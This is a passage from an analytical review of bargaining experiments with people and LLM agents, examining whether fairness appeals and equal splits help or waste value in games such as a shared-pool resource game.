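The average distance was about 0.08, so fairness talk was associated with a reduction of about a sixth. Part of this association comes from the coding, which counted any proposal of equal division as fairness talk, so a group that agreed on an equal split in the chat would almost always be coded as using it.

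It is also hard to tell whether the talk led to the offers or the offers led to the talk. In the 89 games where two firms merged first, fairness talk before the first merger was associated with more equal offers after it, and competitive talk with less equal ones. The inequality of the early offers did not predict the later talk, which suggests that the talk came first.

The result for social talk complicates the contrast between fairness appeals and politeness. Greetings and chit-chat give no reason for any division, but games with proportionally more of them were more likely to end in an exact equal split. McGinn and colleagues conclude that pure social talk did not materially affect payoffs, which fits the distance measure but not the odds of an exact split. Friendliness may make people more willing to share equally. The link may also come from measuring social talk as a share of all messages,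 because groups that accept an equal split at once have short conversations, in which a single "hello" makes up a larger share. The results don't show which explanation is right. They support the claim that fairness talk is associated with equality, but not the stronger claim that friendly talk without reasons has no such association.

The second study tested causation by assigning the messages at random. Another 126 people played 126 games with one set of payoffs. For two minutes before each game, every player had to send at least five messages from one of two menus. One had 13 fairness messages, such as "We should be even", and the other had 13 competitive ones, such as "We have unequal bargaining power." Both also included "Hi", "Howdy", "Yes" and "Good call". The players then had three minutes to chat freely and make offers.

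| | Fairness messages | Competitive messages |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 57 | 69 |
| Exact equal three-way splits | 30% | 9% |
| Average distance from equality | 0.09 | 0.11 |

A difference of 21 percentage points is large, given that the messages were not binding and the players could say whatever they liked afterwards. The average distance changed much less. The messages apparently led some groups to an exact equal split and had little effect on most of the others. Each person played three rounds, so the 126 games are not fully independent and the difference is less certain than it would be if they were.

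The experiment had no group with neutral messages, so fairness messages may have made equal splits more common, competitive messages may have made them rarer, or both. The menu of fairness messages also mixed reasons, such as "I would rather be fair", with bare proposals, such as "An even split?", so the experiment cannot show whether giving a reason had any effect beyond that of proposing the split.

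Both studies measured how equally the players shared, not how efficiently. In this game every three-way merger is worth 400 points no matter how the players divide them, so an equal split does not reduce the group's total. The results do not show whether fairness talk would help in a game where the division changes the total.

### When everyone has to agree

Equal splits can raise the total if they prevent delays that shrink it. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, had groups of five people divide 250 tokens. A randomly chosen member proposed a division, and all five had to accept it. Each rejection reduced the remaining tokens by 20%. Under a standard model, the proposer keeps 90 tokens and offers the others 40 each, because 40 is the most they can expect from waiting.

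| | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted divisions | Proposer got the most in over 85% | Exact equal split in over 90% |
| Groups with delays | 44% | Under 7% |
| Share of the tokens that groups kept | About 85% | 99% |

Proposers were more likely to offer an equal split when the group had discussed fairness and less likely when members had discussed their own interests. The experiment varied whether people could chat but not what they discussed, so this part of the result is a correlation.

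In an earlier experiment with almost the same design, Agranov and Tergiman required only three votes out of five, and chat had the opposite effect. Members wrote to the proposer privately and undercut one another for a place in the majority, so the proposer kept more. An appeal to equal shares influences the allocation when the speaker's consent is necessary. Each agent's consent is effectively necessary in the shared-pool game, because either agent can ruin a round by ordering too much.

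Lu and Stancsics studied cases between these two extremes. Their 144 participants bargained by chat for five minutes in groups of three. All three players together could divide 100 points, but the two small players could earn nothing without the "big" player. The researchers varied how much the big player could earn with just one small player. At 10 or 30 points, leaving someone out makes no sense, because the remaining pair would have less to share than the roughly 67 points they would get from an equal three-way split. At 90 points, the big player can credibly threaten to leave either small player out.

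They compared the results with two theories. The Shapley value gives each player its average contribution to the total over all the orders in which the three could join. The nucleolus is based on how much each subgroup could earn on its own, and it makes the least satisfied subgroup as well off as possible.

| Value of a deal with one small player | Big player's average | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
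|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 37 | 33 |
| 30 | 35 | 43 | 33 |
| 90 | 41 | 63 | 90 |

Bargaining power mattered, but much less than either theory predicts. Equal or nearly equal splits were the most common outcome in all three versions and in a fourth, in which one player contributed nothing to any group but still received about 20 points on average. When a deal with one small player was worth 90 points, big players sometimes got more than half the points, but only by leaving someone out, which reduced the group's total by ten points.

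GPT-4o sorted the roughly 6,000 chat messages by topic. Most messages about the division did not use a fairness argument, even though many groups split equally. Fairness arguments were somewhat more common where power was more unequal. Lu and Stancsics suggest that weaker players relied on them because they had little else to bargain with. If so, more fairness talk is a sign of conflict even though it also helps resolve it, and simply counting appeals could make them look less effective than they are.

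GPT-4o also applied the fairness label rather loosely. In the transcript the researchers print, one player proposes 45 points each for itself and a second player and nothing for the third. The second player replies "fair i'm down", which GPT-4o labelled as a fairness argument. Yao and colleagues' rule would probably exclude this reply as generic agreement. Such replies could account for some of the difference between the versions, since pairs rarely excluded anyone when power was more equal.

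### When people have earned different shares

In the experiments described so far, an equal split was the obvious meaning of "fair". Gantner, Horn and Kerschbamer (2019), in *The role of communication in fair division with subjective claims*, gave people a reason to disagree about what was fair. Their 792 participants first took a general-knowledge quiz and each earned two, three or four points depending on their rank. Groups of three then shared a sum equal to 12 plus the product of their points, so a group with two, three and four points had 36 to divide. Before bargaining, each person privately reported what a fair division would be.

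| Points contributed | Equal share | Share in proportion to points | Average share that group members called fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

On average, people's idea of fairness lay between the two standards. Each group then divided its sum under four procedures. Some groups could chat for three minutes before each procedure, and others could not.

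One of the procedures was a demand game with fines. Each player claimed an amount, and if the claims exceeded the total, every player paid a fine of 1.1 times the excess. Suppose three players have 36 to share and each claims 14, only two more than an equal share. The claims exceed the total by six, so each player pays 6.6 and keeps 7.4, which leaves the group with 22.2 of the 36. Under this procedure, groups lost about 25% of the total when they could not chat and almost nothing when they could.

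In another procedure, the players took turns proposing a division until all three accepted one, and they lost 10% with each delay. About 70% of groups agreed at once without chat, and 94% to 98% did with it. With chat, equal splits rose from 36% of outcomes to over half, while proportional splits hardly changed. The players who had contributed most gave up the most. Across the procedures, their opening claims with chat fell below the share that their group had privately called fair.

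The chat logs suggest that a proposal's success depended more on whether it came first than on whether it was equal. When all three players could read every message, about three quarters of groups settled on the first proposal that anyone made. Groups settled on 78% of equal first proposals and 74% of those that gave more to players who had contributed more. But two thirds of individual responses to equal proposals were immediate agreement, compared with about half for unequal ones.

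People also chose the standard that suited them more often when fewer people were watching. Among those who had contributed least, 25% asked for an equal division in the shared chat and 48% did in private chats with one partner at a time. Among those who had contributed most, 30% asked for a proportional division in the shared chat and 40% did in private. Gantner and colleagues attribute this to a wish to appear fair in front of the group. A negotiation between two AI agents is closer to the private chats, since no third party is there to object. An experiment with people cannot show whether an audience would affect AI agents in the same way.

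### Rival standards of fairness

The demand game has only one fair-looking division because the players are identical and value every point equally. Real resources rarely meet these conditions. Suppose two agents buy ten units of stone for two workshops. The first workshop has orders for 12 units and makes one point of profit on each. The second has orders for eight units and makes four points on each. The first paid 30% of the cost of the stone and the second paid 70%. Four common standards recommend four different divisions:

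| Standard | Stone for the first workshop | Stone for the second workshop | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quantities | 5 | 5 | 5 and 20 |
| Equal payoffs | 8 | 2 | 8 and 8 |
| Need, in proportion to orders | 6 | 4 | 6 and 16 |
| Contribution, in proportion to payment | 3 | 7 | 3 and 28 |

The first agent does best when payoffs are equal, and the second when shares are based on contribution. Each can call its preferred division fair without lying. But if each orders the share it called fair, the orders total 15 units, and both get nothing under the rules of the shared-pool game. Because "fair" no longer refers to a single division, the agents first have to agree on a standard, which is the same kind of bargaining problem they started with.

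Private information makes agreement harder, because an agent's claim about its need or payoff may be a bluff. Equal quantity is the only one of these four standards that both agents can apply without trusting each other. This makes an equal split easy to agree on, whether or not it suits the two agents' projects.

Compromise has a different weakness. Suppose two players negotiating over ten units each open with a demand and then split the difference. If the first asks for *a* units and the second for *b*, the second is offering the first 10 − *b*. The midpoint gives the first player:

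(*a* + 10 − *b*) / 2

| First player's opening demand | Second player's opening demand | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When bargainers split the difference, each extra unit in the opening demand adds half a unit to the result. In the folding-bike deal from Anthropic's market, an opening price of $95 instead of $75 would have raised the midpoint from $65 to $75, and "let's meet in the middle" would have sounded just as reasonable. Player A in the chat about 100 points also benefited from a high opening. After demands of 60 and 50, a proposal of 40 looked like a concession, although it was still more than an equal third.

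A player who expects to split the difference should therefore open as high as it can without ending the talks. If both players do this, they end up with five units each, as in the last row. Their demands then carry no information about what either of them needs, and in the shared-pool game they need that information to find a better allocation than the midpoint.

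## When an equal split wastes value

In the demand game, an equal split wastes nothing because every point is worth the same to both players. Real resources are often worth more to one party than to another, or are useless below a minimum amount. An equal split can then waste some or all of the available value.

### Two resources and opposite preferences

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) sets up a negotiation in which the division that looks fair is not the most valuable one. Two agents divide 100 units of resource A and 100 of resource B. Agent 1 values each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1 point, while Agent 2 values each unit of A at 1 point and each unit of B at 2.

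| Division | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each resource to each agent | 150 | 150 | 75% |
| All of A to Agent 1, all of B to Agent 2 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| All of B to Agent 1, all of A to Agent 2 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

All three divisions give the agents equal payoffs, so equality is no reason to prefer splitting each resource in half. Starting from that split, Agent 1 can trade one unit of B for one unit of Agent 2's A. Each agent gives up 1 point and gets 2. They can repeat this trade until, after 50 trades, each has all of its preferred resource and 200 points.

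The waste grows as the agents' preferences diverge. If each agent values its preferred resource *k* times as much as the other one, the efficiency of halving both is:

(*k* + 1) / 2*k*

This is 75% when *k* is 2 and 62.5% when *k* is 4, and it never falls below 50%. But if both agents value A at 2 and B at 1, every complete division is worth 300 points in total, so an equal split wastes nothing. "Half of each is fair" can therefore describe either a wasteful plan or an efficient one. To know which, each agent has to find out what the other prefers, which here would take one honest sentence from each.

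Albayaydh and Zhao ran this negotiation with two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, 30 times each. They told the agents to find a division acceptable to both and did not suggest looking for trades. In the negotiations that ended in a recorded deal, efficiency averaged 75.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 76.1% for Llama 4 Scout, almost exactly what halving both resources would give.

The averages do not prove that the agents halved everything. Albayaydh and Zhao do not report how many deals were even splits, and they varied the agents' values between trials, so an even split was not always 75% efficient. Two of the agreements they quote were close to even. In one, an agent took 57 units of A and 43 of B, and the other was for 60 and 40. With the values in the table, deals like these would be 78.5% and 80% efficient if the agent that preferred A got the larger share of it, and 71.5% and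 70% efficient if the other agent did.

Albayaydh and Zhao say that agents default to an even split because it "sounds fair", but this is a guess about the cause, since they did not count fairness language. When agents had to state each offer in a fixed format, as a share of each resource, average efficiency rose to 83.5% for Llama 4 Scout but stayed at 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Applying formal fairness criteria

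In the two-issue trade, the equal split is only just envy-free and proportional, because each agent values both shares at 150 points, half of the 300 it assigns to the whole supply. If each agent instead takes all of its preferred resource, it values its own share at 200 and the other's at 100, which comfortably meets both criteria. An agent that checked only for envy and proportionality would accept either division.

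The Nash product does distinguish them. It multiplies the two parties' gains over having no deal:

Nash product = (Agent 1's gain) × (Agent 2's gain)

John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should settle on the division with the highest product of their gains. This product is 150 × 150 = 22,500 for the halves and 200 × 200 = 40,000 for the specialised division. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) explains that the product reflects both efficiency and equality. It rises if one party gains and the other loses nothing, and for any fixed total it is highest when the gains are equal.

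Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, define a compromise by what the parties prefer instead of by quantities. They score each outcome for each party by the share of all possible outcomes that the party considers no better. A compromise is the outcome that maximizes the lower of the two scores. In the two-issue trade, splitting A and B in half scores 50% for both agents. Giving Agent 1 all of A and Agent 2 all of B scores 75% for both, and every other division scores below 75% for at least one agent. This division is therefore the compromise, even though it splits neither A nor B.

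Echenique and Núñez also propose a procedure for reaching such an outcome. One party offers a set of outcomes, and the other either picks one or replies with a set of its own, which must be at least as large. The first party must then pick from that set. If the first party offers only a few outcomes that suit it, the other can reply with an equally small set that suits the other instead. Echenique and Núñez prove that the parties reach the compromise if both play optimally. An arbitrator can run the procedure without knowing what either party wants, but the proof assumes that the parties know each other's preferences, which agents in the shared-pool game do not.

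### When half is not enough

In the two-issue trade, every unit has some value to both agents, but in the shared-pool game an agent needs a minimum amount to earn anything from a project. Suppose two agents share ten units of stone, and each needs six to complete a project worth 9 points. There is only enough stone for one of them to finish. If they take five each, neither earns anything, so they do no better than if they had overdrawn the pool.

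If one agent takes six units and the other takes four, the first earns 9 and the second earns nothing. This is the best total they can reach in one round. Over two rounds, the possible plans look like this:

| Plan for two rounds | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Efficiency | Envy-free | Proportional | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five units each, both times | 0 | 0 | 0% | Yes | No | 0 |
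| Six for Agent 1, both times | 18 | 0 | 100% | No | No | 0 |
| Six for each agent in turn | 9 | 9 | 100% | Yes | Yes | 81 |

Within a single round, the agent with four units envies the agent with six, but neither envies the other if each has five useless units. Agents that insisted on avoiding envy in every round would therefore never earn anything. Taking turns satisfies all the criteria when the agents judge it over both rounds, so the fairness of a division can depend on the period over which they assess it.

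In this example, a promise to take turns can work without enforcement, as long as each agent expects the other to order six units when its turn comes. The agent that gets six units first has no reason to refuse to give way later. If both agents order six, the orders exceed the supply and it earns nothing, the same as if it had given way. The agents still have to agree on who goes first.

When only one round is left, the agents can toss a coin for the six units. Each then gets 4.5 points on average. The result is unequal, but the agents had equal chances, and the expected total is 9 points instead of 0.

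### How rarely agents take turns

In the games where the projects stayed fixed, Yao and colleagues measured turn-taking by checking whether the higher earner changed from one round to the next. It changed in 16.3% of these comparisons. The higher earner changed after every round in only 2.2% of games, or about eight of 360.

In some of these games, the agents had no reason to take turns, either because both could earn their maximum at once (a compatibility ratio of 1.0) or because one agent's memory was wiped after every round. But 120 of the 360 games had both a conflict of interest and two agents that remembered earlier rounds. Even if all eight fully alternating games were among those 120, the rate would be only 6.7%, below the 12.5% expected if a coin toss had decided which agent earned more in each round.

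The 16.3% figure is harder to interpret. The formula counts a tie as a lead for the second agent, so a move from equal payoffs to a lead for the first agent counts as a change even though neither agent has given way. Taking turns also requires agents to abandon an allocation that has just worked, and they were often slow to do this. After a round without an overdraw, pairs repeated the same allocation 51.5% of the time.

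Other studies have found similar problems in simpler games. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) recounts an early experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 could not match simple conventions for alternating. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play games in which each agent repeatedly chose between two actions. In one of them, called Snowdrift, the actions amount to giving way and holding firm:

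| | Partner gives way | Partner holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives way | 3 each | 1 for the agent, 5 for the partner |
| Agent holds firm | 5 for the agent, 1 for the partner | 0 each |

Without messages, two of the four models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, changed their action almost every round. Usually both agents in a pair changed together, giving way in one round and holding firm in the next, instead of taking turns. Among the pairs that changed action every time, 88.2% of Qwen pairs and 79.7% of Granite pairs moved in step like this. Each agent in these pairs averaged 1.5 points per round, half of the 3 points it would have earned by taking turns.

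Letting each agent send one sentence before each round made their behaviour much steadier. Across all four models and four games, agents changed their action in 18.9% of cases with messages and 63.8% without. The combination equivalent to both giving way in Snowdrift also became more common in every game. In Snowdrift, agents do as well by always giving way as by taking turns. In the ten-stone example, two agents that both give way get five units each and earn nothing, so talk that encourages both to be accommodating can help in one game and do harm in another.

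### Settling for a "middle ground"

The two agents quoted earlier, who settled on a "middle ground" of five units of stone each, were in the fourth and last round of their game. Agent A had first proposed to take six units and leave Agent B four, along with whatever other resources B needed. B had asked for the reverse, saying that with six units and a little wood it could run a project twice and earn 18 points.

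B told A what six units were worth to it, but not what it could do with four or five. A did not mention its payoffs in the published lines. They agreed on the midpoint between their two proposals without comparing the payoffs from the three divisions.

B's description fits the scenario with wood, stone and gold worked through earlier, in which Agent 2 earns 9 points for every three units of stone and one unit of wood. If the agents were playing that scenario, their options were as follows:

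| Stone for A and B | A earns | B earns | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 (A's proposal) | 18 | 9 | 93% |
| 4 and 6 (B's proposal) | 9 | 18 | 93% |
| 5 and 5 (the "middle ground") | 9 | 13 at most | 76% at most |

A needs three units of stone for each run of its best project, so a fifth unit is useless to it. The middle ground therefore gave A no more than B's proposal did, and B earned at least five points less. B could earn 13 points only by using its two spare units on a second, less valuable project. If it overlooked that option, both agents earned 9 and efficiency fell to 62%.

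The middle ground was therefore not Pareto-optimal, and it did not make the payoffs equal either, unless B overlooked its second project. A could have accepted B's proposal without losing any points. Because this was the last round, B could not have offered A the larger share next time, but the agents could have chosen between the two original proposals at random. Each would then have had an expected payoff of 13.5 points, more than either could earn from the middle ground.

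The judge labelled this round "coordination withdrawal", meaning that an agent retreats to a less valuable plan because conflict or an earlier failure makes a better one seem risky. If both agents had insisted on six units, they would have overdrawn the pool and earned nothing, so the compromise was much better than continuing the dispute, though worse than either of the proposals it replaced. Yao and colleagues separately classify equal purchases that lead to a suboptimal result as "perfunctory fairness", which they found in 6.1% of all rounds.

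### How people trade equality against the total

Galeotti and colleagues tested how much people will give up for equal payoffs. At the University of East Anglia, 112 participants bargained in pairs, with new partners from round to round. In each of 22 games, the two partners saw two or three possible pairs of payoffs and had two minutes to chat and agree on one. If they didn't agree, neither earned anything.

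In six of the games, participants could choose among three options: equal payoffs, 40 points for one person and 120 for the other, or the reverse. Six matching games offered only one of the unequal options. The equal payoffs ranged from 30 to 80 points each.

| Equal option | Efficiency of the equal option | Pairs choosing it over two unequal options | Pairs choosing it over one unequal option |
|---|---|---|---|
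| 80 each | 100% | 94.5% | 92.9% |
| 70 each | 87.5% | 83.0% | 91.1% |
| 60 each | 75% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| 50 each | 62.5% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| 40 each | 50% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 30 each | 37.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

Most pairs chose the equal option of 60 points each, even though it wasted a quarter of the possible total, the same proportion as the half-and-half split in the two-issue trade. But in this game, raising the total meant making one person worse off, whereas in the two-issue trade both agents could have had more and remained equal.

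Support for the equal split collapsed when it gave each person 40 points instead of 50. The person who would get 40 from an unequal deal loses 10 points by accepting it over 50 each, but loses nothing when the equal split is 40 each, and the other person then gains 80. Galeotti and colleagues found the same pattern in games where both people would earn more from an unequal deal, such as 60 and 120 instead of 50 each. Only 3.6% of pairs in those games chose the equal option when either person could be the one to get more.

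The choice between 40 each and an unequal deal has the same structure as the ten-stone example. Subtracting 40 from every payoff leaves a choice between nothing for both and 80 points for one. In 40% of these negotiations, the participants played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to decide who would get more. They had come up with this themselves and nothing bound them to the result, but across the games people almost always respected it. When only one unequal option was available, they hardly ever used it. People accepted a random choice when it gave both of them the same chance of the better payoff.

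The switch from equal to unequal deals was more gradual than the Nash product predicts for people who care only about their own earnings. With 70 points each, the product is 4,900, compared with 4,800 for the unequal deals, so such people should choose the equal split. With 60 each, it falls to 3,600, and they should all switch to an unequal deal. Galeotti and colleagues explain the gradual switch by differences in how much people care about equality and about other people's earnings.

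Over all 22 games, pairs also chose equal payoffs more often when there were two unequal options (39.6%) than when there was one (35.0%). Under Nash's theory, removing an option nobody chose should not change the outcome. If a pair prefers 60 each to both unequal deals, it should still prefer 60 each when one of those deals is gone. Galeotti and colleagues call the difference a compromise effect, because the equal option becomes more attractive when it lies between two extremes. The effect is small and did not appear in every comparison, but it could help explain why five units each seemed reasonable to the two agents disputing six. Their opposing proposals made five the middle option without making five units more useful.

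Two assistants also coded whether each pair had mentioned fairness or equality, and agreed well (kappa = 0.88). Pairs mentioned one or the other in 25.2% of the negotiations that ended in equal payoffs, 10.6% of those that ended in unequal payoffs and 19.6% of those that ended without a deal. Most pairs that chose equal payoffs therefore mentioned neither. Among the games with two unequal options, such mentions were most common (35.7% of negotiations) when the equal option gave each person 60 points and people had to weigh equality against a substantially higher total.

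The participants could see every payoff, so they could tell that 40 each could become 40 and 120 without asking what the other person wanted. Agents with private information have to discover such improvements by talking. The fact that these participants rarely chose wasteful equal splits therefore does not mean that people would outperform AI agents in the shared-pool game.

### Missing a gain that costs nothing

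*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that had to discover each other's preferences. Two families of models negotiated 160 job offers and supplier contracts. Each contract had five issues with five possible settings each, making 3,125 possible deals. Each agent had a private table showing how many points every setting was worth to it.

The researchers designed the issues to give the agents something to find out. On one issue, the agents' interests were directly opposed. Two others mattered more to one agent than to the other, so they could trade concessions as in the two-issue trade. A fourth mattered little to either agent. On the last issue, both agents wanted the same setting, so they could choose it without either giving anything up.

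| | AI agents | Random deal that both sides would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that were Pareto-optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of the possible joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Deals that missed the best setting on the shared issue | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of negotiations, but only one of those 154 deals was Pareto-optimal. Pareto-optimality is a strict standard when there are 3,125 possible deals, because one slightly wrong setting on a minor issue is enough to fail it. The agents' deals lost a fifth of the joint value, which is a better measure of how much the mistakes mattered. They lost somewhat less value than random acceptable deals, but were no more likely to include the setting that both agents wanted.

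Agents that meet in the middle on every issue could waste value on issues where they want the same thing. Suppose a June start date is worth 20 points to the employer and 10 to the candidate, an October date is worth nothing to either, and the values fall evenly in between. If each assumes that the other wants October, they may compromise on August and earn 10 and 5 points. Stating their preferences would have led them to June and doubled both scores. Research has long found that human negotiators wrongly assume a conflict on issues where their preferences match.

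Li, Chen and colleagues, however, attribute the losses to the agents' poor understanding of their partners, not to fairness talk, which they did not measure. After each negotiation, they showed a model the transcript and one agent's private points, and asked it about the other agent's preferences. It identified the other agent's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and recognised the shared issue 36.9% of the time.

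They also found that the model tended to project its own preferences onto others. They made it an outside reader of the same transcripts, with preferences of its own, and varied only those preferences. It identified an agent's top priority 66.6% of the time when its preferences matched the agent's, and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. Deliberate deception seems to have mattered less. Agents instructed to be honest about their priorities lost 19.5% of the joint value, compared with 21.6% for agents allowed to mislead, and the difference could be due to chance.

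Misreading the partners' preferences was only weakly linked to worse deals. The researchers split the negotiations in half by how accurately the model had read those preferences. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. The more accurate half found the shared setting more often, but still in only 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% for the less accurate half.

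## Comparing fairness appeals with the efficiency of the outcome

An equal split can waste value whether or not anyone calls it fair, so wasteful splits alone do not show that fairness appeals are associated with poor outcomes. The shared-pool game allows a direct comparison because Yao and colleagues labelled the fairness appeals in all 2,880 rounds and knew the joint optimum for each.

The judge found a fairness appeal in 502 rounds, or 17.4%. It found one in 11.9% of rounds that reached the joint optimum, 23.6% of rounds that fell short of it without an overdraw, and 23.3% of overdrawn rounds. Appeals were about twice as common when the agents missed the optimum.

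### How often rounds with appeals reach the optimum

These percentages give the chance of an appeal for each outcome. The chance of each outcome given an appeal also depends on how common the outcomes are. Yao and colleagues report that 15.7% of rounds were overdrawn, but they give no overall figure for optimal rounds. Averaging their optimum rates over the six pairings and three compatibility ratios gives 52.2%, and working backwards from the appeal percentages gives almost the same figure, 52.6%. If 52.2% of rounds were optimal, the remaining 32.1% were neither optimal nor overdrawn.

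The table applies the appeal percentages to these shares. Only the totals in the bottom row come from the paper, and the other counts are estimates.

| Outcome | All rounds | With an appeal | Without an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1,503 | 179 | 1,324 |
| Suboptimal, no overdraw | 925 | 218 | 707 |
| Overdrawn | 452 | 105 | 347 |
| Total | 2,880 | 502 | 2,378 |

For example, 11.9% of 1,503 optimal rounds is 179. The share of rounds that reached the optimum is then:

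With an appeal: 179 / 502 = 36%

Without an appeal: 1,324 / 2,378 = 56%

Overdraws explain only part of this gap. They occurred in 21% of rounds with an appeal and 15% of those without. Among rounds without an overdraw, 45% of those with an appeal were optimal, compared with 65% of those with no appeal.

The gap in efficiency is probably much smaller than 20 percentage points, because many suboptimal rounds came close to the optimum. Average efficiency over all rounds was about 78%. Optimal rounds contribute 52 points of that and overdrawn rounds contribute nothing, so the remaining 26 points come from the 32% of rounds that were suboptimal, which must have averaged about 81% efficiency. If this average was the same with and without appeals, overall efficiency was about 71% in rounds with an appeal and 80% in the rest. The actual gap is unknown because Yao and colleagues do not report efficiency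 separately for the two groups.

Errors by the judge could move these figures in either direction. In the small check against human labels, more than a third of the rounds the judge marked had not been marked by any human. If such errors were unrelated to the outcome, they would make the gap look smaller than it is. But the judge saw each round's efficiency before labelling it, and may have been more likely to mark a borderline remark when the round had gone badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Relabelling the same transcripts with the outcomes hidden would show whether this happened.

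### Appeals may be a sign of conflict

None of this shows that appeals made the outcomes worse. Agents have little reason to argue about fairness when both can get what they want, and those are also the rounds in which the optimum is easiest to reach. The averages below cover all six pairings of models:

| Compatibility ratio | Optimal rounds | Overdrawn rounds | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
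| 0.5 | 31% | 25% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 15% | 78% |
| 1.0 | 71% | 7% | 89% |

Suppose appeals had no effect and the chance of an optimal round depended only on the ratio. If half of all appeals came from games at 0.5, 30% from games at 0.8 and 20% from games at 1.0, then 46% of rounds with an appeal would be optimal, compared with 53% of rounds without one. The ratio would then account for about seven points of the 20-point gap. For it to explain the whole gap, at least 80% of appeals would have to come from games at 0.5, which would put an appeal in more than 40% of the rounds at that ratio. Such a concentration is possible but would be extreme. Yao and colleagues do not break down appeals by ratio, so the ratio's actual contribution is unknown.

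The choice of models may also matter. At a ratio of 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash reached the optimum in 22% of their rounds together, while at 1.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached it in 91%. If the pairs that coordinated badly also used more fairness language, that language would be correlated with poor coordination even if it had no effect on coordination.

The round number could have a similar effect. In games where the partner stayed the same, pairs first reached the optimum after 1.6 rounds on average. Once two agents have found a good plan and their projects stay fixed, one can write "same as last time" and neither needs to justify anything. The agents also wrote less as the game went on, which left fewer chances for an appeal in later rounds. A failed round, however, may prompt an appeal in the next one.

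The judge marked threatening language in only 68 rounds, and about a third of those were optimal, much the same as for fairness appeals. Threatening a partner is very different from appealing to fairness, but an agent that does either is usually in a dispute. By contrast, about half the rounds in which an agent volunteered details of its projects were optimal, close to the average for all rounds.

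A fair test would compare rounds with and without appeals at the same ratio, between the same models and at the same point in the game. Some disputes would still be harder than others, so to measure the effect of an appeal, researchers would have to add or remove it while keeping the proposal the same, then let the agents continue.

### Fairness claims between people

People negotiating over camping supplies show a similar pattern. Chawla and colleagues counted how often each person made each type of remark in 396 dialogues and correlated the counts with the results. Their fairness label mostly covers people defending their own share.

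| Type of remark | Joint points | Speaker's points | Partner's points | Speaker's satisfaction | Partner's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness claim | −0.140 | −0.084 | −0.090 | −0.159 | −0.185 |
| Someone else's need, such as a child's | −0.176 | −0.045 | −0.174 | −0.101 | −0.160 |
| Speaker's own need | −0.003 | 0.022 | −0.026 | −0.061 | −0.091 |
| Small talk | −0.022 | −0.002 | −0.025 | 0.086 | 0.068 |

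When people made more fairness claims, they and their partners both scored slightly lower and were less satisfied. This doesn't fit a simple transfer of points from partner to speaker, which would have raised the speaker's score. Small talk had almost no relation to points, but people who made more of it were a little more satisfied. Because small talk and fairness claims went with different results, there is good reason to code them separately.

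The number of fairness claims correlates only weakly with joint points (−0.14), accounting for about 2% of the variation. Bad offers may also be causing the complaints, since someone offered one package out of nine has more reason to say the deal is unfair.

Chawla and colleagues made one of the comparisons missing from the shared-pool study. The most points a pair could earn together was 36, 39 or 42, depending on how much their preferences differed. The correlations generally stayed the same when the researchers controlled for this maximum, so differences in it do not explain them. Other differences between the dialogues could still explain them. Long arguments leave room for more remarks of every kind, and when someone walked away, each side got only five points. People walked away in only 36 of the full set of 1,030 dialogues, but a joint score of ten is so low that a few such cases could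 produce much of a correlation this small if complaints preceded them.

The result applies to self-serving claims, not to every fairness appeal. Someone who suggests "Let's split the water evenly so it's fair" may be looking for a plan that suits both people. The correlations leave out the coordination label, which covers many proposals to share.

### Identical purchases as a measure of perfunctory fairness

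Yao and colleagues measure perfunctory fairness, the use of an equal division as a shortcut, without the judge's fairness labels. They look for rounds in which both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource, which happened in 12.5% of rounds (about 360). The outcome was suboptimal in 48.8% of these, and they classify those suboptimal rounds, 6.1% of all rounds, as perfunctory fairness.

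| Model | Rounds with identical purchases | Perfunctory fairness | Share of identical purchases that were suboptimal | All rounds that missed the optimum when the model played itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9% | 7.3% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12.7% | 6.7% | 53% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.7% | 4.7% | 44% | 36% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, and the final one includes overdraws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of perfunctory fairness mainly because it matched its partner's purchase most often. Its rounds with identical purchases were no more likely to be suboptimal than its rounds overall.

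That comparison matters for the overall figure too. If nearly half of identical purchases are suboptimal, this suggests a costly habit only if other rounds do better. Whether they do depends on what "suboptimal" means:

| Treatment of overdrawn rounds | Suboptimal share of identical purchases | Suboptimal share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as suboptimal | 48.8% | 48% |
| Keep them in the total, but do not count them as suboptimal | 48.8% | 32% |
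| Leave them out altogether | 48.8% | 38% |

Identical purchases were no worse than average if overdraws are counted, but were suboptimal 11 to 17 percentage points more often if overdraws are not counted. That difference is too large to be chance in about 360 rounds.

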